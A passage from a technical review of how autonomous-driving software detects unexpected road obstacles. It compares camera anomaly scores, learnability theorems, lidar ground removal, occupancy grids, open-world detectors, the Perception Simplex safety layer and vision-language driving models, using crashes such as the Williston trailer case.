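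*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows how much the measures can differ. On Lost and Found, its method improved on Maskomaly by 2.9 points in AUROC but 50.2 points in average precision. Using text prompts for unfamiliar objects, it reached an average precision of 75.0%, the highest in the paper's comparison. On the track with conspicuous anomalies, it reached an average precision of 92.8% and an FPR95 of 2.9%, but Maskomaly did about equally well. Newer methods seem to have improved most on small obstacles.

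These results are strong, but researchers tested their own methods against competitors they chose, so the results don't establish which method is best. The benchmarks also focus on scenes that contain an anomaly. On ordinary roads, nearly every frame contains none, and any pixel marked in such a frame is a false alarm. Software can discard small or short-lived patches of marked pixels, which removes many of these false alarms but also some distant obstacles.

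### Why a crossing trailer may raise no alarm

Both benchmarks define anomalies as objects outside the categories of Cityscapes, a standard collection of street scenes, and "truck" is one of those categories. So a method that flagged a truck because it was seen from an unfamiliar side would get a worse score. The benchmarks don't measure how well a method detects a familiar object in an unfamiliar view, which was apparently the problem at Williston.

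An unfamiliarity score may also fail to flag such a truck. The classifier that Alcorn and colleagues tested mislabelled many rotated objects with high confidence, so a threshold on the softmax share would have accepted them. Whether energy or Mahalanobis distance would have done better depends on the features the network calculates for the object.

None of the scores helps much if the network confidently classifies a white trailer as sky. The sky logit is high, so the energy is low. The features are close to the average for sky, so the Mahalanobis distance is small. Ensemble members trained on the same images may all predict sky. In a mask-based method, a pixel on the trailer might be assigned with 97% weight to a mask that has a 98% probability of being sky, which gives an anomaly score of only 0.05. The trailer's wheels or lower edge could still get high anomaly scores, but not its large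 white side.

Limiting the search to the road reduces false alarms but can cause more misses. The side of a high trailer appears around and above the horizon, so a filter that keeps only anomalies on the road surface could discard it even when its score is high.

### Whether OOD detection can be learned at all

A better score might fix some of these failures, but Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that no method trained only on familiar examples can work for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data. They call the problem learnable if, as the training data grow, a method's error approaches the lowest error its type of model could achieve on each combination under consideration.

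One difficulty is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose a tenth of familiar inputs are overexposed patches of sky, a tenth of unfamiliar inputs are overexposed white panels, and the two look identical. Let α be the share of unfamiliar inputs on the road. A detector that accepts these patches as familiar misclassifies a fraction 0.1α of all inputs, and one that rejects them misclassifies 0.1(1 − α). The better choice depends on α, which can't be estimated from the training data because they contain no unfamiliar examples.

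Fang and colleagues express this as a condition that must hold for every α if the problem is to be learnable:

$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

Here *h* is a decision rule, $R^{\text{in}}$ and $R^{\text{out}}$ are its error rates on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and $R^{\alpha}$ is its error rate on the mixture. "Inf" means the lowest achievable value. In the example, the right side is zero, because accepting everything makes no errors on familiar inputs and rejecting everything makes none on unfamiliar ones. The left side is the smaller of 0.1α and 0.1(1 − α), so the condition fails. Since unfamiliar inputs are rare on most roads, minimizing the number of errors would mean accepting every such patch and missing every such panel.

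The second theorem shows that, even without overlap, learning is impossible for models that could reject any given input, can accept infinitely many inputs, and have a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a type of model can fit. Ordinary neural networks generally have a finite VC dimension. For fully connected networks, including those with a softmax or energy threshold, Fang and colleagues showed that the problem without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number of possible two-megapixel colour images has more than 14 million digits, so a guarantee that depends on that number being finite has no practical value.

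Fang and colleagues also identified cases in which detection is learnable. One is far-OOD detection with a suitable model, where unfamiliar inputs stay at least a fixed distance from familiar ones. In another, the familiar data can follow only a finite number of distributions, and a single decision rule comes close to the lowest possible error on both the familiar data and every relevant kind of unfamiliar data. They left open when detection is feasible for near-OOD inputs, which resemble familiar ones in content or style. They suspected that overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs may be acceptable in some problems with several known categories. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved similar impossibility results for AUROC, so measuring only how well a detector ranks inputs doesn't avoid the problem.

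In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) found that detection is learnable in more cases under a weaker definition of learnability, which lets the amount of training data needed depend on the distribution. A lack of overlap between the two kinds of input still isn't enough, but detection becomes learnable if a minimum distance separates them, or if they don't overlap and the probability density of either kind is smooth enough. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work because real data and benchmarks have such properties.

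The theorems rule out a detector that works for every unfamiliar input, but not a useful one for mattresses and animals on the road. A pale trailer against a pale sky is close to the overlap case, at least in the part of the image where the two look alike.

### What a car can do with a flag

Slowing down is the simplest response to a flagged region. If a car at 33 m/s brakes at 2 m/s² for two seconds, its speed drops to 29 m/s, and its stopping distance at 7 m/s² falls from 78 to 60 metres. But the car covers 62 metres during those two seconds, so the flag has to come early. The threshold for flagging also has to be high enough that shadows and harmless litter don't keep slowing the car. Conformal methods can set this threshold for a chosen miss rate, provided the calibration images resemble those on the road.

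The car can also warn the driver or hand over control, as Corbière suggests. A driver who takes five seconds to respond at 33 m/s travels 165 metres in that time, and a small obstacle may not be visible from that far away. A handover better suits lasting conditions, such as snow or a dirty lens. It also relies on a driver who may not be paying attention, as in the Williston and Tempe crashes.

A flag gives no reliable distance, and the flagged object may be a picture on the road surface or something behind a barrier. Another detector can check the region for a solid object before the car brakes hard. Corbière gives the example of a system that relies more on active sensors when its camera is uncertain at night. The Tesla at Williston could have used such a flag, since its cruise-control mode allowed braking for an unclassified object that the radar confirmed. But a trailer that the network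 confidently labels as sky produces no flag, so the other detector must also search the parts of the scene that the camera software has not flagged.

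## Detecting obstacles without classifying them

A car can avoid an object without knowing what it is. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, a proposal for a backup braking system, put this argument in mathematical form. Let *x* be the car's position and $O_i$ the area that obstacle *i* covers. Then

$$\prod_i \mathbf{1}[x \notin O_i] = \mathbf{1}\Big[x \notin \bigcup_i O_i\Big]$$

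where $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. On the left, the car checks each obstacle separately. On the right, it checks only the total occupied area. The two sides are always equal, so the software doesn't have to divide that area into objects or name them.

Classifying an object still helps to predict where it will go. A car that detects obstacles without classifying them can brake for a pedestrian in its lane, but has less information to predict whether a pedestrian at the kerb will step into the road.

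### Surfaces that rise from the road

Two cameras mounted side by side see an object at slightly different horizontal positions. The shift between the images, called the disparity, is

$$d = \frac{fB}{Z}$$

for a focal length *f* in pixels, a distance *B* between the cameras and an object at distance *Z*. Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016), in *Lost and Found*, used cameras 21 cm apart with a focal length of 2,300 pixels. An object 20 metres away then has a disparity of 24 pixels, and one 100 metres away a disparity of under 5. If the software is wrong by a quarter of a pixel, its distance estimate is off by about 0.2 metres at 20 metres and about 5 metres at 100.

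On a flat road, disparity grows steadily toward the bottom of the image because lower rows show nearer ground, while on an upright surface it stays the same because every row is equally far away. Pinggera and colleagues, who worked mainly at Daimler, divided the image into small patches and fitted two planes to each, one close to horizontal and one close to vertical. For each plane, the software calculated how the patch from the left image should look in the right image and compared the result with the actual pixels. It marked the patch as an obstacle if the upright plane fitted better by a large enough margin.

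The method tests each patch separately, so it needs no model of the whole road. Stixels, an older method that used such a model, produced far more false alarms on difficult roads because it sometimes got the shape of the road wrong.

To test these methods, the team recorded the Lost and Found dataset, which later became part of the Fishyscapes benchmark. It has 112 stereo sequences with 2,104 annotated frames and 37 types of obstacle, such as a pallet, a tyre and a toy car. The software could detect obstacles as low as 5 cm from 20 metres away, with few false alarms. A car travelling at about 37 mph can stop within that distance if it brakes hard and reacts at once. Over the whole test set, the best settings covered about 40% of the average obstacle's pixels while producing three false boxes per frame. In one example scene, all the methods missed a low piece of timber.

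### Lidar points above the ground

A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, so it measures a column of points in each direction. Most of the lower points are on the road. Bansal and colleagues analysed Depth Clustering, an existing algorithm that removes these ground points and groups the rest into objects.

The algorithm assumes that the lowest point in each column is on the road. It then moves up the column and calculates the slope of the line between each point and the one before. If the slope changes by more than a threshold, here 10 degrees, that point and everything above it in the column count as an obstacle. As an example, take a lidar 2.2 metres above a flat road and an upright box 45 metres away:

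| Beam angle below horizontal | What the beam hits | Slope from the previous point |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0° | Road, 42 m away | 0° |
| 2.5° | Box, 0.24 m above the road | 4° |
| 2.0° | Box, 0.63 m above the road | 90° |

The algorithm detects the box at the third beam. If the box were only half a metre tall, the third beam would pass over it and the algorithm would take the single point on the box for road. An obstacle therefore has to be tall enough for two beams to hit it, or close enough that one beam produces a steep slope. Bansal and colleagues proved this, and calculated that the 64-beam lidar in Waymo's public dataset can detect anything taller than half a metre within its 75-metre range.

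Depth Clustering uses no neural network and no training examples. It processes a scan of 169,600 points in 40 milliseconds on one core of a small embedded computer. But ground removal depends on well-chosen settings, and Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) criticize such methods in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* as noisy and likely to miss many smaller objects.

### Occupancy grids

An occupancy grid divides the space around the car into cells and stores the probability that each one is occupied. A lidar return raises the probability for the cell where the beam stopped and lowers it for the cells the beam passed through. Cells behind the return keep their old value because the beam did not reach them.

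The software usually stores each probability *p* as log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, because it can then combine readings by addition:

$$l_{\text{new}} = l_{\text{old}} + \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - l_0$$

Here *p* is the probability that the latest reading alone would give, and $l_0$ is the log-odds before any readings. If a cell is equally likely to be full or empty at the start, $l_0$ is zero. A reading of 0.7 then adds ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.847:

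| Readings of 0.7 | Log-odds | Probability that the cell is full |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.847 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 1.695 | 0.845 |
| 3 | 2.542 | 0.927 |
| 5 | 4.236 | 0.986 |

Five weak readings thus produce near certainty, but only if they are independent. If all five come from the same stray reflection, they provide little more evidence than one reading, and the probability should stay near 0.7. The result also depends on the starting value, since with a prior of 1%, five independent readings would raise the probability to only 41%.

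The update also assumes that a cell doesn't change, which is wrong when a truck drives into it. Suppose the lidar has found a cell empty 20 times, each time with a reading of 0.3. When a trailer moves into the cell, it takes 20 readings of 0.7 to bring the probability that it is occupied back to 50%. At ten scans a second that takes two seconds, in which a car at 74 mph travels 66 metres. Designers can shorten this delay by limiting how certain the estimate for a cell can become. If the log-odds can't fall below −2, which is a probability of 12%, three readings are enough to raise it to 63%. The drawback is that three false readings would raise it just as far.

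### Learning occupancy from camera images

A neural network can estimate an occupancy grid from cameras alone. It computes features for each image, uses the known camera positions to match those features with cells in a three-dimensional grid, and gives each cell a probability of being occupied. Some versions also predict a category for each cell, but the car can brake without knowing the category.

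The training data commonly come from cars with both cameras and lidar. Developers combine many lidar scans of a scene to mark each cell as full, empty or unobserved. The network receives only the images and predicts the probability *q* that each cell is full. The usual penalty is $-\ln q$ for a full cell and $-\ln(1-q)$ for an empty one, and unobserved cells are left out. Cars that run the trained network don't need lidar.

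Using lidar to label full cells removes one cause of misses in ordinary detectors, which learn to treat an object as background when human annotators leave it out. A lidar records a solid surface even if nobody has a name for it, so a mattress becomes a training example of a full cell.

The network still has to learn from its training scenes which image patterns indicate occupied cells. Van Dijk and de Croon's depth network had no list of categories either, but it still treated a refrigerator pasted into the image as flat road. If pale, featureless areas near the horizon were nearly always sky in the training images, a network could learn to mark the space there as empty. The network also learns errors in the lidar labels. A thin object that falls between the beams is labeled "empty", so training teaches the network to ignore similar objects.

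### Detectors that report unknown objects

Class-agnostic detectors draw boxes around objects without naming them. Open-world detectors name objects from the categories they have learned and label the rest "unknown". *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) introduced the open-world task and ORE, one of the detectors later tested on CODA. In this task, a detector first learns some categories, must report all other objects as unknown, and learns more categories once people have labelled them.

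ORE uses unlabelled image regions that look like objects as training examples of unknown objects. It confused unknown objects with familiar ones less often than Faster R-CNN, but one part of it needed labelled examples of the unknown categories. *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) criticized this requirement, and later comparisons, including the one in *Open World DETR* (2022), use ORE without that part.

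The usual test uses COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 categories. In its first stage, detectors know 20 categories and must find objects from the other 60. Recall has risen a good deal, as the figures in *Open World DETR* and Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *NEST*, show:

| Detector | Year | Unknown objects found |
|---|---|---|
| OW-DETR | 2022 | 7.5% |
| PROB | 2022 | 19.4% |
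| Open World DETR | 2022 | 21.0% |
| OrthogonalDet | 2024 | 24.6% |
| NEST | 2026 | 43.5% |

The steady rise may be partly due to which detectors the table includes. *Addressing the Challenges of Open-World Object Detection* (2023) claimed a gain of 18.6 to 20.7 percentage points over the best earlier recall for its detector, which Zhang and colleagues don't include in their comparison.

Zhang and colleagues also traced where their detector lost the unknown objects. When it could choose only from known categories, it drew boxes around 67% of these objects but gave each one a familiar label. It labeled trucks as cars in 66% of cases, an error that would hardly affect a decision to brake. They then added the label "not known", and the detector applied it to most of these objects. But it could keep only 100 boxes per image, and patches of background got higher "not known" scores than real objects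 did. The median score was 0.84 for background and 0.69 for unknown objects, probably because unknown objects look more like the known categories than background does, as a zebra looks more like a horse than a wall does. As a result, the detector reported only 0.5% of the unknown objects, although it had drawn suitable boxes around most of them.

NEST corrects this by ranking the boxes by how well each seems to fit an object of any kind. The ranking part learns only from boxes that overlap labelled objects, so it isn't penalized for a good box around an unlabelled truck. NEST also tries to assign unknown objects to broad groups, such as "animal" or "vehicle". In the last stage of a separate test, when it had learned 60 of the 80 categories, it chose the correct group for about half of the unknown objects it had found. Such a rough label could help a car predict that an unfamiliar animal may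 move.

A recall of 43.5% is still low for a safety function, and recall doesn't count false alarms. *Knowing the Unknown* (2026) points out that a detector can increase recall just by drawing more boxes, so the paper caps the number at 100 per image. NEST used more of its 100 boxes for unknown objects than its competitors did. When Zhang and colleagues gave NEST and its competitors the same number of boxes for unknown objects, NEST still found 1.2 to 1.6 times as many of those objects.

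Results also depend on which categories are missing from training. *PROB* (2022) notes that it is harder to generalize from animals to vehicles than from dogs to cats. NEST's first-stage recall fell to 30.8% when the test kept related categories together, so that entire groups were unfamiliar. Nobody has shown how these figures from everyday photographs carry over to roads.

### Unexpected objects in lidar scans

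Nekrasov and colleagues built STU to test lidar software on real roads. They drove a car with a 128-beam lidar and eight cameras past objects such as buckets, chairs and a surfboard, none of which belonged to a category in the training data. In 68 of the 70 sequences, the team placed the objects on quiet roads, with spotters watching for traffic. In the other two, the team came across the objects while driving. The test counts only objects within 50 metres that return at least five lidar points.

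Most of the software they tested scores each point by how unfamiliar it looks, as camera methods for anomaly segmentation do, and it performed badly. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, later improved the results by training on artificial obstacles, which they made by raising random patches of road into bumps.

| Method | Average precision for points | Objects found | False objects per correct one |
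|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 0.95% | 26.1% | 89 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 5.17% | 16.8% | 12 |
| Li and colleagues | 61.3% | 25.6% | 1.5 |

Neither paper gives the last column, but it can be calculated from two scores that both papers report. These are the share of objects found, *R*, and the recognition quality, *Q*, which combines misses and false detections. The number of false objects per correct one is $2/Q - 1/R - 1$.

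Li and colleagues describe their average precision as more than ten times the previous best, but that comparison uses the original baselines and omits a 2025 method by several of the same researchers. Their method found no more objects than the simplest baseline, so the gain comes mostly from fewer false alarms. Like the open-world tests, STU counts an object as found only if the detected shape overlaps the real one by at least half. A car might still brake correctly for some objects counted as missed.

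The lidar had returned points from all the objects in the test, so the misses were software failures. In one scene, the network confidently labelled a chair on the road as "other vehicle", but a car would still brake for that. In an example from Li and colleagues, an ordinary network labelled an armchair as road, which is much more dangerous. False alarms also occur. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) shows scans in which an ensemble gave high anomaly scores to many points on ordinary roads and buildings.

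### The white trailer and the clearance test

Stereo cameras have trouble measuring the distance to the side of a plain white trailer. To find the disparity, the software shifts a patch of the left image sideways until it matches the right image, and on a uniform surface every shift matches equally well. The trailer's long upper and lower edges don't help much, because a horizontal edge looks the same when it moves sideways. Only the ends, the wheels and any lettering or dirt give a clear match.

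Pinggera and colleagues' software reports a result only for patches with enough texture, so it would return no result for most of the panel. Software that uses these results should treat such a gap as unknown, not as free road. If it fills the gap from neighbouring pixels, it could assign the sky's distance to the trailer. The Williston Tesla had a single forward camera, so it couldn't have used stereo.

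Lidar supplies its own light and doesn't need texture. Painted metal normally scatters enough of that light back to the sensor, although a very shiny surface can reflect the beam away. The gap under the trailer complicates ground removal only slightly. Suppose the lidar is 2.2 metres above the road and the trailer is 30 metres away, with its lower edge 1.1 metres above the road. A beam pointing 2.2 degrees down passes under the trailer and hits the road 57 metres away. The next beams, at 1.9 and 1.6 degrees, hit the trailer's side one above the other. The slope between these two points is 90 degrees, so Depth Clustering would detect the trailer.

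The car must then decide whether it fits underneath. If $h_{\text{low}}$ is the height of an object's lower edge, $h_{\text{road}}$ the height of the road below it, $H_{\text{car}}$ the car's height and *m* a safety margin, the car can pass only if

$$h_{\text{low}} - h_{\text{road}} > H_{\text{car}} + m$$

The Williston Tesla was 1.44 metres tall, so with a margin of 0.3 metres it needed 1.74 metres of clearance. A trailer with its lower edge at 1.1 metres is too low for the car to pass under, while a sign at 5.2 metres is high enough. The car's map has to store heights to distinguish the two, because a flat map records only whether anything is above each square of road. A car using a flat map would either stop at every bridge or, if the designers removed overhanging objects from the map, drive into the trailer.

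The test also needs the height of the road under the object, not just under the car. If the road ahead climbs by 4% and the software assumes it is level, everything 100 metres away appears 4 metres too high above the road. The trailer's edge then appears to be at 5.1 metres, and the car drives on. If the road drops by 4%, a sign at 5.2 metres appears to be at 1.2 metres and causes phantom braking. A lidar can correct this by measuring the road just in front of the object, as long as some beams reach it there. Beams about 0.3 degrees apart hit a surface 75 metres away at points 0.4 metres apart vertically, which is precise enough to distinguish a trailer from a bridge but not to tell whether a tall truck fits under a low bridge.

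### Perception Simplex

Bansal and colleagues used Depth Clustering to check a car's main driving software, which they call the mission layer. The check, which they call the safety layer, looks in the mission layer's output for an object matching each obstacle that Depth Clustering finds. If it finds none, it calculates where the obstacle could move in the time the car needs to stop. If that area overlaps the car's planned path, the safety layer overrides the mission layer and brakes.

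The safety layer ignores what an obstacle is and uses its height only to decide whether the car can pass underneath. This makes it simple enough to analyse mathematically. Bansal and colleagues proved that the car will not hit a stationary obstacle that the mission layer has missed, provided that the obstacle reaches a specified minimum height and the car's speed stays below

$$v = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD} - aL$$

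Here *a* is the braking rate, *L* is the longest delay before braking starts, and *D* is the distance at which the safety layer is certain to detect the obstacle, minus a safety margin. For a simulated 32-beam lidar, a minimum height of 0.75 metres, braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the limit was 17.71 m/s, or about 40 mph. This corresponds to a *D* of only 21 metres, although the lidar's range was 100 metres. The delay was optimistic, since the two parts of the safety layer together took up to 48 milliseconds in the team's measurements, but that would lower the limit only to about 17.4 m/s.

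The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Every beam that hits something solid must return a signal. This can fail in rain, fog or dust, or with mirrors, glass and very dark surfaces. By the team's rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth, so 75 metres becomes 75 centimetres.
- The obstacle must be wide enough to catch a beam, which at 75 metres means about 17 cm.
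- At least one beam must hit the road in front of the obstacle.

The proof also covers only the removal of ground points. An error in the later steps, which group the remaining points and filter out noise, could still cause the system to miss an obstacle.

Bansal and colleagues tested the detection step on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's dataset. Of about 98,000 labelled obstacles, 7,565 were at risk of a collision and far enough away for the roof lidar to detect. An automatic comparison accepted 7,402 detections and left 163 possible misses. The researchers checked these by hand and judged none to be real. In 153 cases the box in the dataset was too large or misplaced, and in the other ten the algorithm had split one vehicle into two parts. The result is impressive, but many of the detections are of the same vehicle in successive frames, so there were far fewer than 7,565 independent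 trials.

The team then ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a stopped vehicle at various speeds and distances. In a third of them, they deleted the vehicle from the mission layer's output. Below the speed limit, the safety layer did as well in these runs as a car that braked from the first moment. Above the limit, cars using the safety layer had more collisions than cars that braked immediately. False detections also caused some unnecessary braking, which had little effect on speed in the one example the paper shows. The researchers didn't measure how often this would happen on real roads.

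At Williston the trailer was much taller than 0.75 metres, so a lidar could have detected it from further away. If the safety layer had detected it at 75 metres, the same formula would have allowed a speed of about 33 m/s, the speed the Tesla was travelling. But the formula applies to stationary obstacles. If a truck enters the lane when the car is 50 metres away, the car has too little room to stop at that speed, whichever sensor it uses.

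Perception Simplex would probably not have prevented the Tempe crash, because Uber's software had detected the pedestrian but mispredicted her path, and the safety layer stops intervening once the mission layer reports an obstacle. Bansal and colleagues deliberately designed it this way. If a deer jumps in front of the car, hitting it may be safer than swerving or braking in front of other traffic, and the safety layer can't determine which option is safer.

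### Cameras alone or cameras with lidar

Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo also uses lidar and radar, and each company claims its design is safer. Some of the evidence on missed obstacles is independent of both companies.

The case for lidar is strongest for large objects with little contrast. Lidar measures the surface of a white trailer or an overturned truck directly, so simple software can find the object without training on examples of it. A camera network has to infer the same surface from learned patterns. The lidar search in CODA found far more of the large unusual objects than a camera detector did.

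Cameras are better than lidar at detecting small, distant objects. A box 20 cm high and 75 metres away covers about six rows of pixels in an image from the Lost and Found camera, but can fall between two lidar beams 0.3 degrees apart. Pinggera and colleagues preferred cameras in 2016 for this reason and because they were cheaper. Nekrasov and colleagues found that unfamiliarity scores worked much worse on lidar points than on images, although the lidar and image tests used different scenes.

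Lidar also doesn't help if the software discards its data. On the rare categories in nuScenes, the lidar detector CenterPoint performed only slightly better than a camera detector. The networks in the STU tests missed most objects that the lidar had clearly measured. A company that adds lidar but processes its data only with a closed-set classifier therefore loses much of the sensor's benefit.

Musk's objection that other sensors may disagree with the cameras is weaker when the second sensor has a limited role. In Perception Simplex, when the main software doesn't match a lidar detection, the only response is to brake, and only if a collision is possible. The drawback is phantom braking, and Bansal and colleagues don't report how often it would happen on ordinary roads. A direct test would require counting missed obstacles and false braking in the same cars with the lidar on and off, and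 neither Tesla nor Waymo has published such a comparison.

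## Vision-language models and end-to-end driving models on rare objects

Developers can now build driving software on networks pretrained on billions of captioned internet images, which show far more kinds of object than any driving dataset. They can also train a single end-to-end network to turn camera images directly into a path for the car. Such a model has no fixed list of object categories that an overturned truck could fall outside. But in recent tests, most of these models planned paths straight through obstacles, including some that they had evidently detected.

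### Matching image regions to words

An open-vocabulary detector looks for objects described in words. One network turns each candidate region of the image into a list of numbers, *v*, and another turns each phrase into a list of the same length, *t*. The detector then calculates how similar they are:

$$s = \frac{v\cdot t}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

The similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated. Training on captioned images raises a picture's similarity to its own caption and lowers its similarity to other captions. The detector reports a region if the region's similarity to any of the phrases passes a threshold.

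Suppose a detector reports an object only if its similarity to one of the listed phrases is above a threshold of 0.25, and a mattress on the road scores 0.14 for "car", 0.10 for "pedestrian" and 0.31 for "mattress". If the list contains only "car" and "pedestrian", the detector reports nothing. Adding "mattress" lets it report the object without the retraining that a closed-set classifier would need, but somebody has to think of the word. A general term such as "obstacle" may match weakly, because captions seldom describe a mattress that way, and lowering the threshold would cause false detections of shadows and road markings. No phrase helps if the detector never proposes a region for the object, or if the side of a white trailer matches "sky" better than "truck".

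Another model can supply the words that an open-vocabulary detector searches for. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) took the name of an object from a driving model's written reasoning and gave it to such a detector, which located the object in the image. People then checked and corrected the outlines. In a car, this method would let the detector search for anything the driving model can name, but not for objects that model fails to mention.

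Designers can also list what is harmless and treat everything else as a hazard. Picek, Čermák and Hanzl (2024), in *Zero-shot hazard identification in Autonomous Driving*, tried this with ordinary image classifiers. One with 1,000 categories labelled pedestrians as "bulletproof vests", so they switched to one with 100 categories. The second classifier often labelled small vehicles at night as "tank" or "cloud", so they added both words to the harmless list. The software would therefore ignore a real obstacle that it mistook for a cloud.

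### How much time each use allows

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. It usually generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires another pass through a large network. If each pass took 10 milliseconds, a 100-token description of a hazard would take one second. A car at 74 mph travels 33 metres in that time.

That delay doesn't matter when the models search recordings. Xu, Lin and colleagues at Waymo (2025) used rules and language models to build *WOD-E2E*, a public dataset of 4,021 rare situations, including animals, furniture and flooded roads. In a case study, the automatic search reduced 6.4 million miles of driving to 6,888, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those. For one category, the team had Google's Gemini search the recordings for certain rare objects, so people still had to decide what to look for.

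A slower model can also give recommendations to the software that drives the car. In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a "reminder agent" that turns images into a short record of the hazard and a recommended strategy, such as slowing down or yielding. A second model uses this record to choose the strategy. The reminders led to better choices and fewer missing warnings, but neither model controlled a car. Because such a model is slower, it is better suited to a lane closure visible from 200 metres than to a truck that pulls out three seconds ahead.

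Path planning allows the least time for computation. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) reports that its driving model takes 99 milliseconds to turn camera images into a path in a real car, during which a car at 74 mph travels 3.3 metres. To work this fast, the model calculates the path with a separate decoder, because writing the coordinates as text would be inefficient.

Computing limits can also reduce image detail. The simple baseline model that Xu and colleagues trained on their dataset combines the images from eight cameras into one picture of 768 by 768 pixels. If each camera gets an equal square share and covers 60 degrees, a box 30 cm wide and 50 metres away is between one and two pixels across, and pretraining on pictures of boxes can't make up for the lost detail.

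### Naming hazards in dashcam videos

*COOOL* (AlShami, Kalita and colleagues, 2024) describes a challenge based on 200 dashcam videos with hazards such as kangaroos, wild boars, plastic bags and smoke. Entrants had to determine when the driver reacted, identify the hazardous objects and name them. The organizers supplied a box around every object of interest, so the challenge didn't test whether software could find the objects.

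Picek and colleagues came second of 32 teams. They named the hazards by giving Molmo, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, enlarged views of each object and asking for the five most likely labels. This scored 0.162 out of 1 on the final test, compared with 0.009 for the organizers' baseline. Asking for a short sentence instead scored only 0.069. Many objects were tiny, and an answer counted as correct only if it contained the official label. Correct synonyms were therefore marked wrong, so the score understates what the model recognized.

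The team also used Molmo to identify which objects were hazardous. It scored 0.568, about the same as the 0.570 achieved by the 100-category classifier with a rule discarding objects that barely moved across the image. Newer models would probably do better at both tasks. In the follow-up challenge, *2COOOL* (2025), entrants had to search driving data for hazards and write incident reports, which software can do after the drive.

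### Inferring an obstacle from other drivers

Software can also check a detector against the movement of other traffic. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with hand-written logical rules and no language model. If several cars change lanes at the same place and no junction explains it, the rules imply that something is blocking the lane, even if the detector has found nothing.

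In tests in CARLA, a driving simulator, the detector alone recognized a stopped vehicle blocking the road in 23 to 93% of frames, depending on the recording. The combined system recognized it in 100%. But every frame contained an obstruction and every recording contained a collective lane change, so a program that always reported an obstacle would also have scored 100%, and the test couldn't reveal false alarms.

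A harder test used animals missing from the training data. The rules ran only when the perception network's uncertainty was high. The share of animals detected rose from zero to 29% in one simulated town and 33% in another, with no false alarms, although the recordings contained few animals. The method also needs other traffic to observe. At Williston, there may have been none, because the Tesla's cruise control had detected no vehicle ahead for more than a minute and a half.

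### From camera images to a path

An end-to-end model learns mostly by imitating human drivers. During training, it predicts a path from camera images and the car's recent motion, and is adjusted to bring its prediction closer to the path the human driver took. Good drivers rarely have to brake hard for something stationary in their lane, so the recordings contain few examples of this.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models combine this training with a vision-language model. The model writes a sentence of reasoning, such as a decision to slow down for a pedestrian, and the decoder then calculates the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds. NVIDIA reports that, in its own tests, the version with reasoning planned up to 12% more accurately on difficult cases than a version without it, and had 25% fewer close encounters in simulation. Larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, also did steadily better in these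 tests.

Waymo's dataset permits a comparison between developers. Expert raters scored three possible paths for each situation from 0 to 10, and a model gets the score of a rated path if its own path stays close enough to it. Xu and colleagues report these averages:

| Model | Design | Rater score |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | Small image network | 7.54 |
| AutoVLA | Language model | 7.56 |
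| DiffusionLTF | Diffusion model | 7.72 |
| HMVLM | Language model | 7.74 |
| UniPlan | Diffusion model | 7.78 |
| Poutine | Language model | 7.99 |

A language model ranked first, but another did only slightly better than the small network. The developers also trained their systems on different data, so the table can't show how much the language models contributed.

The score is a weak test of whether a car avoids an obstacle. At starting speeds of 25 mph or more, a path loses no points for being up to 4 metres too far along the road after three seconds, or 7.2 metres after five. If the best-rated path stops 3 metres short of an object, a path that ends 4 metres further on would hit the object and still get full marks. Even a path far from all three rated ones gets a score of 4.

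### Obstacles inserted into real scenes

*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tested obstacle avoidance by inserting a computer-generated pedestrian or stationary car into real recordings, on the path the recording car went on to drive. Apart from the object and its shadow, the images were unchanged. Each model planned a path with and without the object, so any difference between the two paths was a response to it. An ordinary detector found the objects in 99.3% of the edited front-camera images, so they were easy to see.

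The table shows how many more of the plans, in percentage points, were safe when the model could see the object. The car would have reached the object after two seconds:

| Model | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, familiar cameras | 35.1 | 35.7 | 25.7 |
| Alpamayo 2, familiar cameras | 34.1 | 15.9 | 25.2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, unfamiliar cameras | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
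| Alpamayo 2, unfamiliar cameras | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| AutoVLA | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| DriveWAM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| SimWAM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

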